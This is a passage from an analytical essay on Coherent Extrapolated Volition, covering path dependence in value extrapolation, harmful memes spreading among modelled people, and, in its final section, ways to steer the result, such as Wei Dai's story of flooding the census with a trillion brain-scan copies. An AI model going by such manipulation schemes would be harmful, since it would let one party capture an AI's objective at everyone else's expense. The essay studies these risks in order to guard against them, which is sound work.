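A commenter on *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, took the objection further. Someone had proposed that people who are mistaken about their own morality, unlike people who simply have a different one, will calculate correctly once others point out the mistake. The commenter replied that there might be several ways to correct a mistaken person, each leading to a different conclusion that no later argument could change. Nothing would then make one of these conclusions the person's true morality. The commenter also worried that nobody could be stubbornly wrong under this proposal, because once people stopped listening to arguments, any contradictions in their views would become part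 of what they value.

Yudkowsky noticed in 2004 that extrapolation can magnify small uncertainties. If someone is unsure what kind of person to become, this could affect millions of their later decisions. But he thought extrapolation could also remove uncertainty. A person who can't decide whether to move to Detroit or Salt Lake City might predictably choose Australia if they were nicer.

Marcello's objection usually doesn't apply to questions of fact. Fred will learn where the diamond is whichever box he opens first, because looking inside the boxes will correct his mistakes. If there are moral truths that people can discover, discovering them might correct his moral beliefs in a similar way. But in *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky bases his hope for agreement on the psychology that people share, including their intuitions about symmetry and simplicity, and doesn't rely on any moral truth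 outside humanity. For example, if three people find a pie, it will occur to all of them that each could have a third. He thinks people who disagree now might agree much more after learning all the facts and thinking for a million years, though he says they might not.

The pie is an easy case because everyone knows who is sharing it. A reader of the same post imagined two "attractors", positions that nearby moral views tend to move towards. In one, people try to give the typical sentient being as many healthy years of life as possible. In the other, they try to give the typical member of their own group the largest possible advantage over everyone else. The reader thought an AI would be equally likely to settle on either. Nothing supports those odds, but the second attractor is plausible, since many societies have enslaved or conquered outsiders while treating their own members fairly. People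 in the two attractors could agree that the pie should be divided equally but disagree about who should get a share.

### Red and blue balls

Even if nearly everyone agreed at the end of a run of CEV, and kept agreeing however long the AI continued the extrapolation, their agreement might not be good evidence that they had discovered what they really want. The Pólya urn, a standard example in probability theory, shows why.

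Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeat. Each ball represents a person's opinion, and each draw represents a newcomer who copies the first person they meet. Neither colour is better, but a colour that gets ahead is more likely to be drawn next.

The chance of drawing red twice in a row at the start is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of drawing blue twice is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability

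k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

regardless of the order in which the colours appear. There are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of getting exactly k reds is 1/(n + 1). Every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely.

The proportion of red balls in any one urn still settles. If 600 of the first 1,000 balls are red, the long-run proportion will almost certainly be within five percentage points of 60%. But before the first draw, the long-run proportion is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two urns will have opposite majorities half the time, and their proportions will differ by 33 percentage points on average. Someone who watched only one urn might wonder why people prefer red, though there is no reason.

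The first few draws have most of the influence. If the first ball drawn is red, the chance that red ends up with the majority rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and if the second is red too, it rises to 7/8.

CEV should be less erratic than this, partly because it would start with billions of people. If an urn starts with 550 red balls and 450 blue ones, red will keep its majority in about 99.9% of runs. Most people already have firm views about murder and honesty, and a few chance conversations would hardly reverse them. But few people have an opinion about what to do with distant galaxies, so the urn for that question starts nearly empty, and early chance events could have a large effect. Chance events can also affect everyone at once. If the AI teaches all the modelled people the same facts in the same order, that order could sway billions of people in the same direction.

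People also respond to reasons, so suppose that nine newcomers in ten copy someone as before, but one in ten works out the answer independently and always chooses red because the evidence supports it. The proportion of red balls will then approach 100% in every run, whatever happened at the start, but it may do so very slowly. The expected proportion of blue balls shrinks roughly as N to the power −0.1, where N is the total number of balls, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many balls. A society that started badly could therefore be wrong for most of the extrapolation, even on a question with a right answer that some people keep finding.

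### Eight worlds of pop music

Researchers can imitate a rerun of history by starting several groups of people from the same point. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by little-known bands to listen to, rate and download.

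One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The other participants also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The website randomly assigned each of these participants to one of eight "worlds", which all started with no downloads, and showed them only the numbers from their own world. The worlds had the same songs and similar people, so if a song succeeded in one world and failed in another, the difference came from chance, which social influence could then magnify.

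When participants could see the download numbers, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so. It also became harder to predict which songs would be popular. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the website listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. The researchers measured each song's quality by the choices of participants who couldn't see the numbers. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times* that "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a world with social influence.

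This resembles the urn, but with a limit on how far popularity can depart from quality. If moral views behaved similarly, every run of CEV would reject the worst ones, while many views in the middle would succeed in only some runs.

Choosing a song is different from choosing a moral view, though. Music Lab participants downloaded songs for free in a few minutes and didn't have to defend their choices. People may resist social influence more when a question matters to them. On the other hand, the participants were influenced by strangers, and people usually care much more about sharing their friends' morals than about sharing a stranger's taste in music.

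A later analysis of the same data, Coco Krumme and colleagues' *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012), makes the experiment less worrying for CEV. It found that the download numbers affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. People who "knew more" in Yudkowsky's sense would have heard all 48 songs, so much of the difference between the worlds might disappear. But this doesn't answer Marcello, whose objection applies to people who have heard every argument. Accepting one moral argument often gives us a reason to reject the next, which rarely happens with songs.

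Michael Macy and colleagues used a similar design for political opinions in *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization* (2019), with 4,581 participants in two experiments. Democrats and Republicans who could see how each party was leaning disagreed much more than those who couldn't. The same opinion could become Republican in one world and Democratic in another. Political opinion is closer to moral choice than music is, although the participants didn't have years to reconsider.

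### Coherence against extrapolation

People could also disagree more as the extrapolation continues, as Armstrong argues in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*. He compares a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their ideologies barely predict whether they are polite or kind to their neighbours. They better predict how they vote and which charities they support, and best predict how they would redesign the universe with unlimited power. Armstrong thinks each one's paradise would almost always be hell for the others.

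CEV is more about what people want for the universe than about how they treat their neighbours. Armstrong expects the clause "were more the people we wished we were" to make agreement harder, because people's ideals differ more than their everyday behaviour. He thinks the clause about growing up together, which is meant to bring people closer, merely hides how hard that would be. He suggests reversing the order by first finding out what humanity coherently wants and then extrapolating it.

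A reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, says that the AI should give the modelled person the AI's own expectations about what will happen, then see what he would choose in situations he could actually live through. It shouldn't just imagine telling a fundamentalist that God doesn't exist and listening to him shout. Abstract ideals would then matter only where they affect such choices. This would remove disagreements that rest on false beliefs, but the utilitarian and the libertarian might share the same expectations and still prefer different outcomes. The same writer acknowledged that he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly when he proposed CEV, and was still unsure how to balance people's verbal decisions against their urges.

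If used in 1750, Armstrong's alternative would have left the abolitionists' views out of the starting point, even though those views were the most worth developing.

Carlsmith raises a similar doubt in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), using one of Yudkowsky's own arguments. Yudkowsky fears that a superintelligence whose values differ slightly from ours would create a future worthless to us, because small differences in values lead to very different outcomes when a powerful agent pursues its values to the extreme. Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't happen between humans. They have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to prevent it. After enough reflection, most people might find one another's ideal futures as worthless as a world full of paperclips.

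Scott Alexander compared moral theories to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area in *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* (2018). Several lines share a track through the city, so it doesn't matter which train you take for the first few stops, but after that they go to different towns. Two people might both want less pain and more friendship, and agree about every law proposed in their lifetimes. If each controlled a galaxy, one might fill it with simple minds in constant bliss, and the other with friends who sometimes suffer.

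Large differences don't have to prevent agreement. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that people could compromise on a joint goal instead of trying to defeat each other, and that cooperation has tended to increase through history. Someone else replied that CEV is an algorithm, not a continuation of historical trends. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought doubt that most people would come to hold the right moral views and be motivated to act on them, even in a society that had avoided catastrophe. They are more hopeful about bargains between people with different values, but warn that threats could spoil these bargains.

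Two people can easily agree to take a galaxy each. A bargain is harder to reach when one of them objects to suffering anywhere and the other wants to be free to cause it. Bargaining also starts from whatever values people have. If accidents led to different values in a second run, each run would still end in agreement, but on a different bargain.

### Acting only where wishes cohere

Yudkowsky replied to Marcello that the AI should be built "to act where coherence exists and not act where it doesn't". This is a good answer to Carlsmith. If people never agree about what to do with the galaxies, CEV might do little more than prevent the disasters that everyone wants to avoid, which would be disappointing but fairly safe.

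Agreement isn't enough when accidents produce it. In the urn, one run in five ends with more than 90% of the balls the same colour. If an AI acted whenever 90% of people agreed, it would act in all of those runs, for red in half of them and for blue in the other half. To avoid this, the AI would have to consider how the extrapolation could have gone as well as how it went.

Yudkowsky's definition of spread requires this. It covers outcomes that depend on quantum randomness, unknown facts, or things too difficult to compute. An AI that estimated the spread before the first draw would see that red and blue were equally likely and leave the question open, but one that waited until the proportions had settled would find very little spread. The result therefore depends on whether the AI imagines enough alternative histories and varies the right things in them.

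The extrapolation might not vary the choices its programmers made. If they decided that everyone should learn economics before ethics, all the extrapolated histories would share that order, and their agreement wouldn't show whether it mattered. Yudkowsky recognised a version of this problem in 2004, when he said that different initial dynamics, all satisfactory, might lead to different final definitions of volition, each acceptable by its own standards. He suggested that CEV could survey these alternatives and look for one that clearly stands out as best. But CEV would have to judge them by some definition of volition, and starting from a different definition might change the result.

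Critics of CEV also doubt that much coherence would remain. A defender on LessWrong replied that people already prefer some ways of reflecting to others, so CEV should leave a person at least as coherent as they are now. This seems right, but a person can be perfectly coherent in each of two runs and still want different things in each. CEV needs the two runs to agree. They would probably agree on paperclips, torture and the extinction of humanity, and much less often on questions that people today have barely considered.

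### Many good futures

Perhaps it doesn't matter if the runs disagree, provided that they all turn out well. The LessWrong user orthonormal defended this view with an example in which an AI creates 1,000 copies of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The copies live together comfortably for as long as they like and discuss what to do with the universe. When a large majority of them agree on a plan that the AI can carry out, the AI carries it out. Orthonormal expected slightly different versions of this procedure to lead to very different futures, but said that a random one of these futures would still be pretty good if the AI carried out the procedure honestly.

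We accept this kind of variation in ordinary life. Parents can be happy whether their daughter becomes a doctor or a musician, even if a chance meeting with a teacher decides which. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great on its own terms* thinks it "literally false" that human values share a single attractor, but adds that alignment researchers can change their goal when they discover it is impossible. Looking for a procedure whose results are all good would be one such change.

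Whether the reply works depends more on how bad the worst results are than on how many results there are. Parents wouldn't be so relaxed if a chance meeting might make their daughter a murderer, and the attractor in which people care only about their own group's advantage seems closer to the murderer than to the musician. Orthonormal's procedure also starts with 1,000 people who share the same memories and values, so it avoids many of the disagreements that CEV would have to include.

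Moorhouse and MacAskill give another reason for caution in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They argue that a future could seem wonderful to its inhabitants and still lose most of the value it could have had, because many things may have to go right at once. For example, if a future's value is the product of ten independent factors, a future that reaches 80% on each has only about 11% of the value of the best one. Different runs of CEV could all produce pleasant futures that fall far short of the best one in different ways. Orthonormal could accept this, since even 11% of an excellent future would be far better than a universe of paperclips. But an accident early in the extrapolation could still lose much of the value the future could have had.

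### Stopping early

Another suggestion is to extrapolate people less. One participant in the LessWrong discussions guessed that values would change in a fairly consistent direction if people were about twice as intelligent, thought for ten times as long and had ten times as much information. With unlimited thought and information, he thought there might be no single result. He compared this to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many hollows in its floor. People who walk downhill from different places will all reach the valley, but they may end up in different hollows if they insist on finding the lowest point. He would therefore use CEV to indicate a direction and extrapolate only a moderate distance.

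This fits Armstrong's and Alexander's examples, in which people agree until they start choosing between extremes. It doesn't fit the urn, where the runs diverge almost immediately. After n draws, the proportions of red balls in two urns differ on average by

n / (3(n + 1)).

This is about 30 percentage points after ten draws, compared with 33 after infinitely many, so stopping after ten would hardly help. Urns that start with more balls diverge more slowly, which suggests stopping early would work best on questions where people already have well-established views.

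Those are also the questions on which people most need time to correct their mistakes. If only one newcomer in ten thinks independently, an urn that starts with 900 blue balls and 100 red ones will still be mostly blue long after the first thousand draws. Stopping the extrapolation early could therefore give the same wrong answer in every run.

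## Could a harmful idea take over during the extrapolation?

In the Pólya urn, neither colour had an advantage, so chance decided which one won, and a second run could go the other way. But an idea that is unusually persuasive, or that people rarely give up once they hold it, does have an advantage and might win in every run. The runs would then have the same outcome, but only because the idea spreads well.

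Suppose that early in the extrapolation a few modelled people come to believe that everyone should care only about their own group, and that only a traitor would question this. This belief is bad for outsiders, and the part about traitors discourages people who hold it from reconsidering. If most of the modelled population eventually held it, the AI might treat it as part of what humanity wants.

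### Growing up together

Extrapolating everyone separately would keep the creed from spreading between people, but it would also keep them from learning kindness from each other. Yudkowsky included growing up together partly to capture the "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", and he thinks humanity's moral memes have improved greatly over the last few thousand years. Opposition to slavery, for example, spread through sermons, pamphlets and conversation, and many who adopted it would probably not have thought of it alone.

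He also expects kind wishes to have an advantage when the AI adds everyone's wishes together. Two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. The wishes of the loyalty creed's followers would also cancel out while they belong to rival groups, because each group wants to favour itself. But if they all came to think of humanity as their group and animals as the outsiders, their wishes would add up, and the AI would not be extrapolating any animals' wishes to oppose them. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated human majority decide whether to give chimpanzees a say.

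Yudkowsky recognizes that bad ideas can be popular, and he suggests that CEV may exclude some memetic dynamics (the ways ideas spread and change) as "not worth extrapolating", such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. He also says in the same essay that memetic forces count if people want them to.

The people who decide this may already hold the idea they are judging. If the AI asks them before the loyalty creed has spread, most will probably say that calling doubters traitors is an unfair way to win an argument. If it asks when 80% of them hold the creed, most will judge the creed by its own standards and say that it spread because people learned the value of loyalty, and that the AI should count it.

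Yudkowsky answered a similar puzzle about wisdom by starting from the present person and working upwards in steps. Here, that would mean asking people today which influences they trust, before the modelled people start talking to each other. This avoids the circularity, and people today could rule out threats and hypnosis without foreseeing the loyalty creed. But they couldn't rule out an influence they already mistake for good sense. And if later versions of these people can revise the rules, as Yudkowsky intends, those who have adopted the creed could change the rules in its favour.

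The psychologist Keith Stanovich explains why it is hard to remove this risk completely. The LessWrong post *Stanovich on CEV* quotes a passage from his book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* about a smoker called John. John wants to smoke but wishes he didn't want to, and he may also have a view about which of these preferences should win. Stanovich thinks no level of preference should be treated as a person's true self, although philosophers have tended to give the highest level that status. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of a crew repairing a boat at sea, who must stand on some planks while they replace rotten ones. The planks they stand on might also be rotten, just as harmful memes can affect the judgements people make about their desires as well as the desires themselves.

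Harmful ideas are a problem for the clause "were more the people we wished we were". Susan Blackmore's review of Stanovich's earlier book *The Robot's Rebellion* describes his example of Huckleberry Finn. Huck wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery, but the morality he grew up with makes him feel guilty about it. His sympathy is better than his principles. An AI that made Huck more like the person he thought he ought to be might have him hand Jim back.

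### Why some ideas spread

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he suggested that ideas evolve roughly as genes do. People hold slightly different versions of an idea, and some versions get copied more often than others. After many rounds of copying, the common versions are the ones that people are most likely to pass on. Taking Children Seriously's *The Evolution of Culture* (2023) summarises Dawkins as saying that a version succeeds by changing its holders' behaviour in a way that makes them more likely to pass it on than people with rival versions are to pass on theirs.

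True and useful ideas often do well under this process. If some people learn that a certain kind of dark cloud means rain, they stay dry, and their neighbours notice. But ideas can also spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. Farlow, Rush and Ceruti, who wrote about memes for the 2022 AI Safety Camp, give the example of religions that encourage marriage but not contraception. Followers of these religions have more children, and parents often pass on their religion. *COVID-19 vaccination attitudes and uptake* explains, in summarising research on cultural evolution, that people also tend to copy those who seem successful or similar to themselves. For example, a good hunter's neighbours may copy his lucky charm as well as his spear, even if only the spear helps him hunt.

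Some of these advantages would matter less in CEV. Having more children wouldn't help a religion if the AI extrapolated only people who are alive today, and the hunter's neighbours would stop copying his charm if they knew why he was successful. But an idea could still spread because people found it comforting.

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* discusses how one such idea could take hold. Successionism is the view that it would be good, heroic or simply inevitable for AI to replace humanity. Kulveit argues that most people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but also want to think of themselves as good. It is uncomfortable to believe both that they are good and that their work may end in disaster. Many people are also sad that AI might make human achievements obsolete. Successionism eases both feelings by treating the replacement of humanity as progress,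 which makes the builders heroes and gives people less to be sad about.

Successionism could arise without anyone deliberately inventing it. Kulveit expects people to keep recombining familiar ideas until some combination relieves the discomfort and catches on. For example, they might combine the ideas that humans are cruel anyway, that AIs are our children, and that preferring humans to machines is a kind of racism. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but this account of why it might spread would also apply if it were true.

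The account is plausible, but Kulveit doesn't measure whether uncomfortable people are more likely to become successionists. They could relieve the same discomfort by deciding that AI isn't very dangerous or that it is better for good people to build it first, both of which Kulveit mentions. Opponents of successionism may also find it comforting to believe that humans are irreplaceable, so we can't reject an idea merely because it makes people feel better.

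Kulveit's account is a problem for CEV because people who know more may have more to feel uncomfortable about. Knowledge can therefore make them more likely to adopt a bad idea, though it can also help them abandon one. Suppose Fred learns in detail how much the animals he has eaten suffered. He could give up meat and live with the guilt, or he could accept a clever theory that their suffering never mattered. The theory would have had little appeal before he learned about the suffering.

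*What if memes are common in highly capable minds?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) goes further in suggesting how much memes might matter. It compares memes to sailors and minds to ships. A ship's speed and capacity help predict where it will go, but knowing whether its crew are merchants or pirates helps more. On this view, the best way to predict what a person will do is to look at the ideas in their head, and what they want may change when they encounter new ones. If the same is true of the modelled people, then to work out what a cleverer Fred would want, the AI would also have to predict which ideas would take hold in his mind along the way.

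Kokotajlo worried that AI systems that behave well at one level of intelligence might not behave well at the next. A complicated idea that would take over a cleverer mind might not affect a mind that can hold only simple ones. Similarly, an idea that no human has ever been able to understand could take over a modelled person who thinks far better than any human, and our experience of resisting human ideas might not help.

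Two replies to Kokotajlo point to weaknesses in the analogy. Daniel Filan said that memes need a population to spread through, so a single powerful AI surrounded by programs no smarter than a spreadsheet would probably not exchange memes with them. But CEV has such a population if it models billions of people growing up together. Donald Hobson thought it was a leap to infer that AIs will be full of memes because humans are. Kokotajlo replied that he was only raising the possibility. The inference is safer for CEV because it starts with humans, although they may become less like us as the extrapolation continues.

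### Do we need memes to explain this?

Many researchers doubt that memetics, the study of memes as things that evolve, explains much. The Skeptic's *A search for meming* (2024) argues that Dawkins's comparison of some ideas to viruses of the mind is vivid but doesn't explain what happens in the brain of someone who hears a story. In *What happened to memetics*, Agner Fog argues that the field suffered partly because theorists with a scientific background tried to isolate a unit of culture and describe it mathematically instead of studying real examples.

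The explanation may also be circular. According to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, many models infer how fit a cultural trait is from how common it becomes, given some assumptions about how people learn. Saying that the trait became common because it was fit then explains nothing. Kulveit avoids this by saying in advance that an idea should spread if it relieves a particular discomfort.

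Researchers also disagree about whether people copy ideas at all. According to *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission*, one side thinks people reproduce what they see almost like photocopiers, and the other thinks they reconstruct it for themselves. If people reconstruct ideas, a creed may change each time someone learns it and drift towards whatever version people find most natural.

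Sometimes many people change their behavior in the same way without any idea passing between them. As countries such as Iran and Korea became richer, families went from having about six children to about two, whatever their religious traditions. *Evoked and transmitted culture models* uses this to illustrate "evoked" culture, in which people respond to their circumstances in similar ways, though it adds that copying usually plays some part too. *Being there* argues that adults keep updating their social attitudes in response to very recent experience, so those attitudes are better modeled by the psychology involved than by natural selection.

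Ordinary psychology can explain why a particular person adopts an idea. For example, it can explain why a frightened recipient forwards a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't. To explain why the surviving letters so often contain threats, we also need to know that people threw most of the others away. *The scam of pseudoscience* defends the meme's point of view for a similar reason. A set of false beliefs can look well designed even when it serves neither its believers nor its promoters, and we can often explain this by asking which features helped it spread.

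CEV could go wrong on either account of culture. If memetics is right, a harmful creed might spread because its holders pass it on. If evoked culture is more important, modelled people who live with scarcity might become harsh without copying anyone, so separating them from each other wouldn't prevent this.

### An idea that people seldom leave

A simple model shows how much depends on whether people can give up an idea once they have it. Each person either holds the loyalty creed or doesn't. In each subjective year, which is a year as the modelled people experience it, someone without the creed has a probability a of adopting it, and someone with it has a probability r of giving it up. If s is the share of people who hold the creed, it changes each year by

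a(1 − s) − rs.

If nobody holds it at the start, the share after t years is approximately

s(t) = a/(a + r) × (1 − e^(−(a + r)t)),

and in the long run it approaches a/(a + r).

Suppose a is 0.1%, so one in a thousand people without the creed adopts it each year. If nobody gives it up, 63% of people hold it after 1,000 years, and eventually almost everyone does. If 1% of its holders give it up each year, the share who hold it never rises above about 9%.

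| Holders who give it up each year | Share after 1,000 years | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 61% | 91% |
| None | 63% | 100% |

Thinking faster doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the modelled people think a thousand times as fast as we do, they will get through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. If nobody gives up the creed, 63% will hold it by then. The long-run share depends only on the ratio of a to r, which speed alone doesn't change. Thinking better might change the ratio by helping people find the flaw in the creed, but it could also help them invent better excuses for it.

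Some ideas make it harder for their holders to give them up. Stanovich uses the term "contaminated mindware" for beliefs and habits that people acquire from others and that lead them to act against their own goals. *A Taxonomy of Bias* lists several ways he thinks such mindware can spread. It can resemble something useful, make its holders want to kill critics, be impossible to disprove, or teach that blind faith is a virtue. It can also make testing seem too dangerous. For example, some groups that practise female genital mutilation believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth, and few parents would risk their baby's life to find out.

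Boudry and Hofhuis (2024), in *On epistemic black holes*, discuss a particularly stubborn kind of belief, that conspirators are hiding all evidence of themselves. If the belief were true, we would expect to find no evidence, so a fruitless search doesn't count against it. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Boudry and Hofhuis suggest that such beliefs can attract even rational people.

Even a 9% share could matter, because Yudkowsky's rules give more weight to strong, clear wishes and make it easier to prevent things than to bring them about. If the creed's holders feel strongly about outsiders and everyone else has only mild opinions, that small minority might stop the AI from helping outsiders.

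Running the extrapolation again wouldn't reveal the problem. If eight billion people each adopt the creed independently with the same probability, the share of believers after 1,000 years will be almost exactly 63% in every run. Nobody could predict whether Fred would be a believer, but humanity's overall view would have very little spread.

In the model, however, good ideas spread in the same way as bad ones. People who learn that the Earth goes round the Sun rarely go back to thinking the opposite, and we hope that people who turn against slavery won't change their minds again. Opposition to slavery would become as widespread as the loyalty creed, for the same mathematical reason. But we expect opponents of slavery to reconsider the question and reach the same answer, whereas holders of the loyalty creed may keep it because they never reconsider.

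### What the model leaves out

In the model, people are equally likely to adopt the creed however many others hold it. But people usually learn ideas from someone. Suppose instead that, while the creed is rare, every hundred holders convert two people a year. If nobody gives it up, the creed will spread from eight people to half of a population of eight billion in a little over 1,000 years. If 1% of holders give it up each year, it will eventually level off at half the population. If more than 2% give it up each year, holders will leave faster than they can convert others, and the creed will die out.

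The second model is more encouraging than the first, because a fairly small improvement in people's ability to reconsider could eliminate the creed. In the first model, people keep adopting the creed however quickly others abandon it. CEV may be somewhere between the two, because a clever person could also invent the creed without hearing it from anyone.

People who have left a creed may also be less likely to return. If nobody in the first model adopts the creed twice, and 1% of its holders leave each year, the share of people who hold it peaks at about 8% after roughly 250 years, falls to about 4% after 1,000, and eventually approaches zero.

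Other omissions make the model understate the risk. It has only one version of the creed, but people would keep producing new ones, and the versions that nobody gives up would accumulate. If only one person in 10,000 adopts such a version each year, about 10% will hold it after 1,000 years and 63% after 10,000. A long extrapolation could therefore favour an idea that hardly anyone finds attractive, as long as those who adopt it never give it up.

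Ideas also affect how people respond to other ideas. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* models people who copy preferences as well as visible traits, and who are more likely to copy someone whose traits they already like. In such a population, people who learn to admire loyalty would listen more to loyal friends and less to critics, so adopting one part of the creed would make them more likely to adopt the rest. The two-state model also leaves out competition between groups. A creed that makes its followers cooperate might help them defeat other groups, even if few people would find it convincing in an argument.

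### Would better-informed people see through it?

Defenders of CEV can reply that harmful ideas would have trouble lasting, because the modelled people would know far more than we do. This reply works well if the idea depends on a false belief. The parents who fear that their baby will die during birth wouldn't have to risk testing that belief, because the AI could give them the knowledge that it is false. They might still have other reasons for the practice, but they would lose this one.

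It might even work for the believer in hidden conspirators. In ordinary life, we can only show him more evidence, which he thinks the conspirators have faked. Yudkowsky's ideal version of the extrapolation adds knowledge directly to a person's mind. If the believer knew that there were no conspirators, he could no longer think they had faked the evidence.

People could also learn how they acquired their values. Suppose Fred adopted the loyalty creed because he was lonely and its followers threatened to shun him if he refused. If he learned this, he might decide he never had a good reason to believe it. Under the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", he could then exclude it from his volition. According to Blackmore, Stanovich distinguishes memes that people absorb without thinking, such as the religion of their childhood, from those they consider before accepting, and thinks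 better critical habits can free people from the first kind. Kulveit hopes that people who know they are under pressure to accept a comforting story will find it easier to resist, but calls this awareness only a "weak antibody".

Knowing where an idea came from won't help its holder reject it if he approves of the origin. Fred might agree that he joined out of fear and be grateful for it, as an adult may be grateful that her parents frightened her into looking before crossing the road. Believing the loyalty creed would make him more likely to feel grateful. The creed also needn't contain any false claims about the world, so the AI might have no fact to correct. Fred could know exactly how outsiders suffer and still think that a good person ignores them.

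The opposite rule, discarding every value that people acquired without reflection, would discard too much. Huck's sympathy for Jim came from their friendship, not from an argument. If he had kept only the values he could defend in the moral terms he knew, he might have lost that sympathy, even though it was right.

A commenter on *Stanovich, 'The Robot's Rebellion' (mini-review)* suggested that experience gives people a standpoint outside their genes and memes, because they learn values from what happens to them as well as from what others tell them. This seems to be one of the better reasons for optimism. Someone who holds the loyalty creed may befriend an outsider and find that he cares about her, whatever the creed requires. Growing up farther together should create many such friendships. But the creed's followers might avoid outsiders, and if the AI models their choices faithfully, it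 will include that avoidance.

We could instead judge values by their results. In the comments on *Stanovich on CEV*, one person proposed asking whether people with a given preference tend to do well in the world, and another replied that what counts as doing well depends on one's values. If the creed's followers think dying for the group is the best thing that can happen to someone, a high death rate won't count against it. Blackmore and Stanovich have a similar disagreement. Stanovich wants people to rebel against their genes and memes for their own sake as individuals, but Blackmore asks why someone shouldn't care more about the ecosystem, or great science and literature, than about any individual.

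Perhaps people don't need a perfect starting point, so long as they can eventually reconsider everything. Evolving Thoughts' *The developmental hypothesis of belief acquisition* argues that a belief we now use to revise others can itself be revised later. In terms of Neurath's boat, the crew can stand on a rotten plank today and replace it tomorrow. This is a good reply to the objection that people must judge ideas with ideas they already have. It fails only if one of the ideas they already have forbids revision, as the loyalty creed does.

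The AI could try to remove such rules by making the modelled people reconsider everything, including whatever they had sworn never to question. That would free Fred from the loyalty creed if he could see its faults once he was allowed to question it. But some good values also work by preventing people from reconsidering. An honest person doesn't consider lying every time it would benefit them, and Gandhi's limit of five pills protects him only because he has made it hard for his later self to take a sixth. If the AI made that later self reconsider the limit on its merits, he might well decide to take the sixth pill.

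## Could someone steer the result on purpose?

The loyalty creed can take over without anyone promoting it. But if people knew that an AI was about to shape the future according to humanity's extrapolated wishes, some would have a strong motive to interfere. They might start before the extrapolation begins, by changing which people the AI models.

### Changing who counts

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy on LessWrong, described one way to steer CEV in a 2010 short story. In the story, it is 2045 and the Singularity Institute is a week away from running CEV. Its rival, Dr. Evil, can scan his brain and run the scan as a computer program, but the program is too slow to help him catch up. He realises that CEV gives every human equal weight and that a scanned human presumably counts as human, so he decides to make a trillion copies of himself. He has storage for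 only a few hundred, but a trillion identical files compress to little more than the size of one. In case the AI counts identical copies as one person, he gives each copy a slightly different experience. If there are eight billion other people, their combined share of the total weight falls to about 0.8%.

Dai's readers proposed several fixes. The AI could group similar minds together, so that a trillion Dr. Evils would count for little more than one. But ordinary people who agree with each other are similar too, so a large majority might have hardly more influence than a tiny sect. The AI could instead weight people by how much thinking they do. Slow or compressed copies would then count for almost nothing, but anyone who could afford more computers would gain influence. Someone else suggested extrapolating every human who could possibly exist. The programmers would then have to define a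 human mind, and their choice of definition could produce almost any result they liked. If they based the definition on the average of all existing minds, Dr. Evil could shift that average by copying himself.

A simpler repair is to extrapolate only the people who were alive on some date before anyone could copy minds, such as 1 January 2000. One reader asked why that would be fairer than 1900, since some groups grew much faster than others in between. The complaint is reasonable, but an arbitrary date still seems much better than letting a malicious person sway the result by making a trillion copies of themselves.

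Another reader noticed that Dr. Evil could get the same result by killing everyone who disagrees with him. An early date would prevent this only if the AI also extrapolated people who had died since then, and it might know too little about them. Yudkowsky's description on Arbital leaves out the dead, partly because they can't complain. The extrapolated living could decide to include them if that would be fair, but if Dr. Evil's side is a majority by then, it is unlikely to vote to include his victims.

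Dr. Evil's plan might fail if each copy wants to rule the universe himself, because the selfish wishes of almost a trillion rivals would cancel out in the way Yudkowsky expects. But he could avoid this by making copies that all want the original to rule. One reader hoped that extrapolation would make Dr. Evil a better person. It might, but another reader replied that we should consider the case in which he stays evil however much he reflects, perhaps because of brain damage.

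The same thing could happen without fraud. A scientist who has never heard of CEV might make trillions of copies of himself, have each one test a different hypothesis, and merge them when one finds the answer. If the AI took its census while the copies existed, he would dominate the extrapolation by accident. Dai had come to suspect that adding up people's preferences was the wrong foundation for CEV, and said he hadn't meant to report a technical flaw with a simple patch.

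Weighting people equally creates a motive for tampering even if everyone agrees on who is a person. A reader on Arbital pointed out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved in building the AI. These people would have the most to lose and would be best placed to change the weights.

### Changing what people believe

Dr. Evil needs technology that doesn't exist yet, but anyone can try propaganda. The question is whether its effects would survive the extrapolation.

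The simple model of the loyalty creed gives a partial answer. Suppose that a propagandist converts a share s₀ of the population before the extrapolation begins. If s* is the long-run share, a/(a + r), then the share who hold the creed after t subjective years is

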